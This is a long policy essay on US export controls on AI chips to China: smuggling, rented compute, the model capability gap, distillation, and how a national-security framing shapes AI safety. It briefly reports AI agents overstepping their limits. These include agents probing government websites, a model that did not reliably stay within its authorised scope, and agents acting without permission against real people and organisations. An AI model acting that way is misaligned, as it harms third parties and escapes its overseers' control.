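Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. This raises the number of controlled destinations from about 40 to about 45, and the commerce secretary can add others. Customers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports each month which chips it shipped, their quantity, their TPP and who received them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls, which gives those governments a reason to cooperate.

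The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve applications, and buyers on an approved list don't need a licence.

Other changes concern companies that design chips and pay a factory such as TSMC's to make them. A Chinese designer could try to order an AI chip while claiming it was for something else. To address this risk, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks that factories and packaging companies should make. They must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless one of several conditions is met.

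The November rule removes some of those options for designers from China, other controlled destinations and the five added countries. In most cases, the designer now needs BIS approval or authorisation. This can also cause problems for designers from friendly countries. Holland & Knight note that Israeli companies can't qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

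The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule has limited practical effect because BIS never enforced it. The rule's country tiers, caps and global licence requirement are gone. BIS has kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so its controls can still apply to a foreign-made chip almost anywhere.

### Controls on models themselves

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have controlled some model weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the rule created a classification, 4E091, for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers kept the weights secret. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about five times that much compute. Exporting weights in this classification would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial for most countries outside a group of close allies. Models with openly released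 weights were exempt, since a licence can't restrict access to files that are already available to download.

BIS abolished 4E091 in November 2026, but the new chip rule can still affect access to models. It covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a Singaporean firm rents 1,000 H100s and uses them all to run a chatbot for Chinese businesses, the data centre may need a licence even though no Chinese company has rented a chip. The rule applies to exports of hardware and to later changes in how foreign data centres use that hardware, so it doesn't cover the same service running on chips that have never left the United States.

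### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would make this indirect method unnecessary by giving the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. The November rule achieves part of this, but a later administration could repeal it as easily as this one repealed its predecessor's rule. A law would keep the power available to later presidents.

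The AI OVERWATCH Act, a response to the H200 decision, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026. If the bill became law, the administration could no longer open the Chinese market to a powerful chip just by changing the review policy.

The MATCH Act aims to bring allied governments' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. Allied controls matter because some of the most important suppliers, such as ASML, are foreign. If the United States stops its own companies from selling a machine to a Chinese factory but an ally allows the sale of a similar one, American firms lose the sale and the factory still gets its equipment.

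## What chip export controls achieve and what they cost

Supporters of US export controls on AI chips have four different aims, which they often merge:

1. Keep advanced chips from the Chinese military.
2. Slow the development of Chinese frontier models.
3. Preserve an American lead that leaves time to make AI safe.
4. Gain something to trade in negotiations with Beijing.

The controls can achieve one aim and fail at another. If they halved the number of chips in China, Chinese frontier models would probably be worse, but the military could still take what it needed from the remaining half. The fourth aim also conflicts with the other three, because Washington can trade the controls away only by letting Chinese companies buy the chips.

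### How many chips China has

Chinese companies have a small share of the world's AI chips, about 5.5% excluding smuggled chips, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. If all these figures are in H100-equivalents, China had about 1.8 million including smuggled chips, or 9% of the world total. The top of the smuggling range, 1.6 million, would raise its share only to about 13%.

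Chinese factories can't yet make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that the Chinese chip maker SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips.

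Memory is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production for now. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that CXMT would make 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. China had also stockpiled 13 million foreign stacks, enough for about 1.6 million chips. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million of those stacks, enough for more than 800,000 chips, in the month between the announcement of American restrictions on this memory and the date they took effect. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow by 2030 as Chinese production grows, so the controls may have their largest effect in the next few years.

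Sales approved by the US government could have supplied China with more chips than smuggling did. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so if most of these were H200s or AMD's equivalent, delivering them all would have increased China's compute by about half. Many seem never to have arrived. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that several large orders had the status "not shipped". Nvidia also says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. But some chips did arrive, since RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in one quarter from licensed sales there.

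### Smuggled and rented chips

Some smuggled chips may reach China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the trade figures don't show what was inside the servers.

Court cases give some idea of how chips are smuggled. In December 2025, US prosecutors accused two men of trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand, "Sandkyan", according to Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Justice Department has charged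 17 people in six such investigations under the Trump administration.

A larger inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud company and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips. A *New York Times* investigation, described in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, alleged that Megaspeed made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed in June. Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list that month, and the Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

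Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a later *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight more months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave permission, and Megaspeed says it obeys all laws. The two departments announced no charges against the company in their statement of 17 November 2026. Part of the difficulty may be that renting chips located outside China to Chinese customers was not clearly illegal before this November's rule.

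Chinese developers may have obtained a good deal of compute by renting it. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent. That is the most Chinese companies could have rented, and they surely used only a small part of it. But even 5% of that total would be 450,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of the median smuggling estimate.

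The November rule soon led Moonshot to cancel a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, and led Samsung and TSMC to halt some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. It is too early to tell whether the customers will find other suppliers.

### How far behind Chinese models are

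Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI reports that, by this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

Other studies compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open models are mostly Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so the comparison is only a rough guide to China's position. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January.

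The gap of 4 to 7 months that Britain's AISI found applies only to cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On a long simulated attack, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, or assuming that open models would soon match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber. The two organisations used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap has grown.

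Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap between the US and China "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). The US could still be several months ahead, since developers may need that long to gain a few per cent.

The measured gap in months between Chinese and American models depends on which models are compared and which tests are used. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about eight months behind a slightly weaker American model and five months behind a slightly stronger one. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth curves to the scores and compare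 those. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured gap of four months could be nearly eight.

### Why a small gap doesn't show that the controls have failed

All these measures show how far behind Chinese developers are with the controls in place. The effect of the controls is the difference between this gap and the gap that would exist without them. Estimating it requires knowing how many more chips Chinese developers would have bought, how much those chips would have sped up their research, how much they would have copied anyway, and how much less China would have spent on its own chip industry.

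Figures for training compute show how hard it is to judge what the controls achieve. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3.2, released in December 2025. The model scored 146.5, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4, which came out five months earlier and took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but if it is about right, DeepSeek nearly matched Grok 4 with about 1% of the compute. A critic of the controls could take this as proof that chips hardly matter, while a supporter could ask what DeepSeek would have built with 100 times as much compute.

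A simplified version of the model by Gan helps here, with *a* again the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* the rate of copying. If the leader advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap settles at the size that makes the follower advance at *v* too. The follower is then this many months behind:

(1 − *a*/*v*) / *δ*

If *a* is a fifth of *v* and *δ* is 0.133, the follower is six months behind, as in Gan's example. In the table, quadrupling compute again doubles *a*, and the last column uses Gan's catch-up formula.

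| Follower's compute | Rate of copying | Months behind while both race | Months to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | Today's | 6.8 | 17 |
| Today's | Today's | 6.0 | 12 |
| Four times today's | Today's | 4.5 | 7 |
| Today's | Half of today's | 12.0 | 24 |

If ending the controls quadrupled China's compute, the measured gap between American and Chinese AI would shrink by only a month and a half, which is less than the amount by which existing measures disagree. But if American developers stopped advancing their AI, China would catch up in seven months with the extra compute, instead of 12. The controls could therefore matter a good deal during a pause, even if they barely affect the gap during a race.

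Nobody has measured *a* or *δ*, so these numbers are only illustrative. The model also assumes that copying doesn't depend on compute, but training one AI system on another's outputs takes chips, so controls probably slow copying somewhat as well.

### Distillation

In this example, halving the rate of copying has a larger effect than cutting China's compute by three-quarters, so American accusations of large-scale distillation by Chinese developers matter. A developer that distils an American model gets some of the benefit of the chips that trained it without importing any. Export controls on hardware can't prevent this, because the developer needs only ordinary access to the model, perhaps through accounts in other people's names.

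Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's ability comes from distillation. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this uneven result, possibly because American models often refuse to write such attacks, so a model trained on their outputs would get few examples to learn from. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot put less effort into cyber skills.

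If distillation is as important as its critics say, American laboratories can do a lot about it themselves by checking who their customers are and watching for unusual use. This would cost less than policing chips in dozens of countries. A determined copier could still spread its requests over thousands of accounts to avoid detection.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The third aim of the controls rests on an argument with five premises:

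1. The controls make Chinese models arrive later than they otherwise would.
2. The longer lead lets American developers slow down without being overtaken.
3. American developers do slow down, and spend the time on safety.
4. The extra work makes their systems substantially safer.
5. China's reaction doesn't add more danger than the extra work removes.

The first premise is likely, given how short of chips Chinese companies are, though nobody knows how large the effect is. The second is plausible for a pause of some months, but the timing matters. Gan finds that some rules that make the leader's development safer can raise the risk to the world if a follower keeps racing. These rules slow the leader most when its systems are already very capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

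On the fourth premise, Gan gives an example in which a one-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan chose the strength of safety research to produce this result, following a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so the drop is not a finding. The example does show how much the argument assumes safety researchers can achieve in a year.

The third premise is the weak one, because American developers compete mainly with each other and a lead over China does not relieve that pressure. In Epoch AI's spring 2026 table, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. The differences between the American models are within the margin of error. A company that paused for six months might stay ahead of Moonshot, but its American rivals would probably overtake it long before the pause ended.

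The evidence so far is mixed on whether those ahead in AI will use their lead to slow down. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after its agents probed government websites, so a leading company will sometimes stop, but it did so in response to an incident, not because it had a comfortable lead. Brundage observes that companies have shortened outside testing, and the Trump administration has stated a goal of global dominance, which both suggest that a lead won't lead to more caution.

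In Gan's example, a year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 35 percentage points. If there is only a 20% chance that developers would use the year this way, the expected reduction is 7 points, before subtracting any harm from China's reaction. The chip rules do not require American developers to spend the time on safety. A government that wanted this benefit would have to add such a requirement, for example a fixed period of testing before any company could release its most capable models or train them further.

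### Military use and bargaining power

The controls are least likely to keep AI out of the Chinese military altogether, because many military uses need few chips. A thousand H100s would be 0.15% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute. Running a capable model is also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both models are Chinese, and the Chinese military can download them. The controls could still limit the scale of an operation, since running thousands of agents day and night would take a lot of hardware.

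American policy has also been inconsistent on this aim. The approvals disclosed in November 2026 included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies with alleged military backing. Nvidia says the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Conditions might keep a chip in a particular building, but it is much harder to check whom the owner uses it to serve.

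Chip exports are useful for bargaining only if China wants the chips and believes that Washington will supply them if its terms are met. The requests for 3.4 million chips show that Chinese companies wanted them. But within about 20 months the United States restricted the H20, agreed to license it, allowed H200 sales, and later tightened the rules on renting, so Beijing would have good reason to doubt that an offer would last. An offer will also be worth less as Chinese memory production grows. Washington could reduce the conflict between bargaining and its other aims by offering chips only to data centres that both countries could audit.

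### What Nvidia and Beijing say about the costs

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, long argued for opening sales to China so that what he called the American technology stack could spread around the world. On this view, the United States is better off if Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software than if they learn to work without them. Huang also repeatedly said he had seen no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates and the court cases. A company spokesperson called the export system "rigorous and comprehensive".

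Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's would reach about half. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang said the company had "dropped to zero" there. Epoch AI found that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, which may overstate how its chips perform in practice. But China is short of chips, so the technology stack argument is mostly about what happens once it can make enough of its own.

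President Trump defended allowing H200 sales by pointing out that Nvidia had moved on to its newer Blackwell chips, so China could have some access while the United States stayed ahead. This argument fits the aim of preserving a US lead better than the aim of denying chips to China's military.

Beijing calls the controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), implying that they are an abuse of American market power rather than a security measure. The controls also burden other countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the November rule gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion for the five countries it added. Honest buyers there may face restrictions because of what other firms did.

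### Effects on stability

A longer catch-up time gives the United States more room to respond to a Chinese breakout, but it also makes China less hopeful of catching up on its own. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their survival, perhaps because they feared a disarming strike, theft and sabotage would look more attractive. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that knows it is far behind competes less, in the sense that it cuts fewer corners on safety. But a state that gives up on the race may turn to other ways of protecting itself.

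There is little evidence of such fear yet. "Economic coercion" is a complaint about trade, and China's main visible response has been to invest in its own chips. This could change if Beijing came to believe superintelligence was close.

The controls may also weaken one of China's reasons for avoiding a war over Taiwan. Fighting could shut TSMC's factories, but Chinese companies have less to lose from that if the United States has already cut them off from TSMC's chips. The effect is probably small, because China would have many other reasons to avoid such a war.

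### Effects on verification

Export controls and verification depend on the same few suppliers of advanced chips, memory and lithography machines. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three would restrict exports of AI chips and two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Export controls also give officials practice in tracking chips from factory to owner. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without rules that make providers identify their customers. The November rule is a step toward this, but the information goes to sellers and the US government, and a treaty would need records that the Chinese government also trusted.

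In other ways the controls make verification harder. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia leaves records with companies that the US government can question. If the developer moves to Huawei chips in China, the US loses that source of information. The controls also give China a reason to build its own complete supply chain, from lithography machines to memory. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort, halting production at the few factories that make advanced chips, works only if inspectors can reach all of them. Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, so the share of production that inspectors might miss is small for now, but it could be much larger by the 2030s.

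Smuggling creates a more immediate problem, because smugglers falsify the sales records that inspectors would need. If 660,000 H100-equivalents have reached China this way, that is 66 times as many as in the hidden cluster from the earlier example. The owners of smuggled chips now have a strong reason to keep quiet, since the US government could punish them and their suppliers. An agreement would probably have to begin with an amnesty for owners who declared these chips, and the US would have to let China keep them.

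## What a national security framing does to AI safety

American officials justify the chip controls on national security grounds, which lets them act unusually fast. The November rule applied to companies immediately, and BIS is collecting comments only afterwards. Some people who worry about loss of control want governments to treat that danger with the same urgency, so they describe it in the same terms. This framing can bring safety researchers money and powerful allies, but it may also change what governments try to achieve.

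### Securitisation

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It has four elements:

1. A speaker, usually someone with authority, calls for action.
2. The speaker claims that something threatens the survival of a state or of something else the community values.
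3. An audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim.
4. The audience therefore tolerates exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of ordinary rules.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that Buzan and colleagues applied the theory to political, economic, societal and environmental issues as well as military ones. E-International Relations' *Does Security exist outside of the speech act?* stresses that the audience matters as much as the speaker. If the audience rejects the claim, the speaker's attempt to securitise the issue has failed.

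In January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an accompanying letter warned of China's growing AI capabilities and offered a five-point plan.

Whether an issue has been securitised is a separate question from whether the threat is real. In 2003, American and British leaders won support for a war by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it did not. Scientists warned of a pandemic for years before 2020, but most governments did little to prepare. A critic who shows that an AI company profits from talk of a Chinese threat has therefore learned very little about whether China poses one. Someone who proves that a threat is real still has to show that exceptional measures would reduce it.

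### What the framing offers

Security arguments can raise a lot of money. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors and a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned about China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," said Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank. But the money was for military AI, and probably little of it went to technical safety.

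Legal authority may be more useful, because a government with national security powers can block an export or investigate a foreign buyer, while a safety researcher can only ask a company to be careful. A laboratory can lock the servers that hold its model weights, but only a government can arrest spies or read a foreign intelligence service's messages to find out what it is after.

Some safety tests need knowledge of weapons that only governments can supply. To test whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers must know which of its answers are right, and much of that information is classified. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. A private company could not easily have checked it alone.

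Some prominent defenders of the framing argue more broadly that the world will become more democratic only if democracies develop AGI before authoritarian states do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. The allies would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies.

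These defenders can mean different things by a threat. A government that sees uncontrolled AI as the threat has a reason to test models and protect weights, while one that sees a Chinese lead as the threat has a reason to hurry. Many policies that officials defend on security grounds draw on both fears, which can call for conflicting actions.

### Does it reward speed?

If national survival depends on leading in AI, a safety rule that slows American companies can look like help for the enemy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the national security framing turns choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". American companies have used this framing against regulation for years. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the country fall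 behind China. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill to require safety tests before powerful models were released said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

Security arguments can also favour caution. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that a race to superintelligence would itself endanger the United States. An official who cares only about American security could accept this argument and want to slow down.

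The events of 2026 give each side some support. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company level with its rivals could therefore continue even if its safeguards fell short. This is the logic of a race, but Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so the pressure would remain even if policymakers in Washington stopped talking about China.

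The summer's incidents then led both companies to stop some of their work. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

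These pauses show that companies will sometimes stop even in a close race. The incidents that prompted them were break-ins and probes of other people's computers, which are clearly security problems. A model that quietly gave thousands of people bad medical advice might not have led to a pause. The companies were also reacting to harm that had already begun, whereas Anthropic's old pledge was meant to stop development before anything went wrong.

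On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the leading American companies signed together, each has less reason to fear that caution will make it fall behind the others. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that does fall behind may still be tempted to relax its precautions.

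### Does secrecy block outside checks?

Companies keep the details of their models secret, and armed forces classify how they use those models. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this combined secrecy leaves military AI without independent scrutiny. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry's power.

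Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, argued that engineers should measure a technology's risks, while democratic institutions should decide how much risk to accept. Engineers then write a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use. Starr developed these methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason why competition with China should exempt AI from them.

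The standards can be very demanding. On one scale, a system at the highest level fails between 0.001% and 0.01% of the times it is needed. To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, under conditions close to real use. Laboratories' safety frameworks usually contain no such figures. For instance, they promise that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, but don't define one. General tests of ability can't supply these figures, since a high score on puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model selects targets.

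On this view, the security framing can make a country less secure. Officials who hurry to adopt AI before China does may install systems that fail in battle or give enemies new ways into military networks. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

In April 2025 their paper treated many warnings about dangerous capabilities as speculation. That view is outdated now that AI agents have broken into real networks. But their point about reliability still holds, because an agent that can break into a network isn't necessarily one that a commander can rely on.

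A defender of secrecy could reply that some results should stay secret, since a list of the nerve agent questions that a model answers correctly would be useful to a terrorist. Governments can also give outside inspectors security clearance, although a government eager to deploy a system may not choose the most critical inspectors. Outside checks on civilian models have survived so far. METR published its own account of the attack on Hugging Face, and Britain's AISI publishes many of its test results. Military use is much harder to see. The public knows about the false report that nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship because journalists uncovered it.

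### Does it narrow safety to weapons and cyberattacks?

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) warns that if people treat safety and security as the same thing, they may neglect one of them. At the time, security seemed more likely to be neglected. A 2023 paper by Touvron and colleagues introducing one of Meta's language models used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times.

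In 2025, Britain and the United States shifted their AI safety institutes towards national security. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its new remit concentrated on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign AI systems and represents American interests against foreign rules that the department considers burdensome.

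The main losers from the change were people worried about discrimination and other everyday harms. A biased program that rejects a job applicant doesn't threaten national security, so neither institute is likely to look into it. Supporters of the change can answer that courts and other regulators already deal with discrimination, and that a small technical body works better with a narrow task. This is reasonable if those regulators have the expertise to examine AI systems, but many probably don't.

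Loss of control has fared better, at least in Britain. The renamed institute discovered in July 2026 that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations. The American emphasis on demonstrable risks is more worrying, because nobody can demonstrate a catastrophic loss of control before it happens. The 2026 incidents make milder losses of control easier to demonstrate, and officials can fit these into CAISI's remit if they treat them as cyber incidents.

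### Does talk of a race create one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of a race from the risks of talking about one. Both the race and the talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. The trust dilemma in the simple race game shows how talk alone could have these effects. With moderate risks, a state should hold back only if it is more than about 58% confident that its rival will too. If speeches about winning cut that confidence from 65% to 50%, the state should race, even though neither side's technology or intentions have changed.

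Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with American companies' pursuit of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". One of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which gives much of the evidence:

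- China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It is mainly about spreading AI through the economy.
- The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
- The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a large state project to build AGI would require.

Some Americans have also made claims that went beyond their evidence. In 2017, according to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, based on evidence that Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*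 calls "threadbare".

People in the security world have made the same objection. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the defence-focused think tank CNAS, argues that describing AI development as an arms race gets the risks wrong and adds new ones.

The competition with China is real, however. In 2017, China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* criticises American strategy and questions the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently, but it accepts that the two countries are competing. Public plans also reveal little about secret programmes, and a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

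There is therefore good evidence that Beijing was not in an all-out race to AGI when these authors wrote, but that evidence is a poor guide to what it would do if American superintelligence seemed close. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, but they also point out that Washington's willingness to sell H200 chips doesn't look like the behaviour of a government that wants to win above all else.

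Talk of a race can also weaken the people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for those arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but an American official who wanted to slow down would have the same difficulty if Xi published such a plan.

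### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US government used a security power against Anthropic, an American company, because of the limits the company placed on its model, Claude. During negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to let a private contractor set limits, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under a law meant to protect military systems from foreign sabotage.

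Two courts have reached different results:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocks the designation |
| 27 August 2026 | The same court | Rules the designation unlawful, but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude |
| 25 September 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law |

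The Californian judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless'*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon can reject Anthropic's terms but cannot tell military contractors to stop unrelated business with the company.

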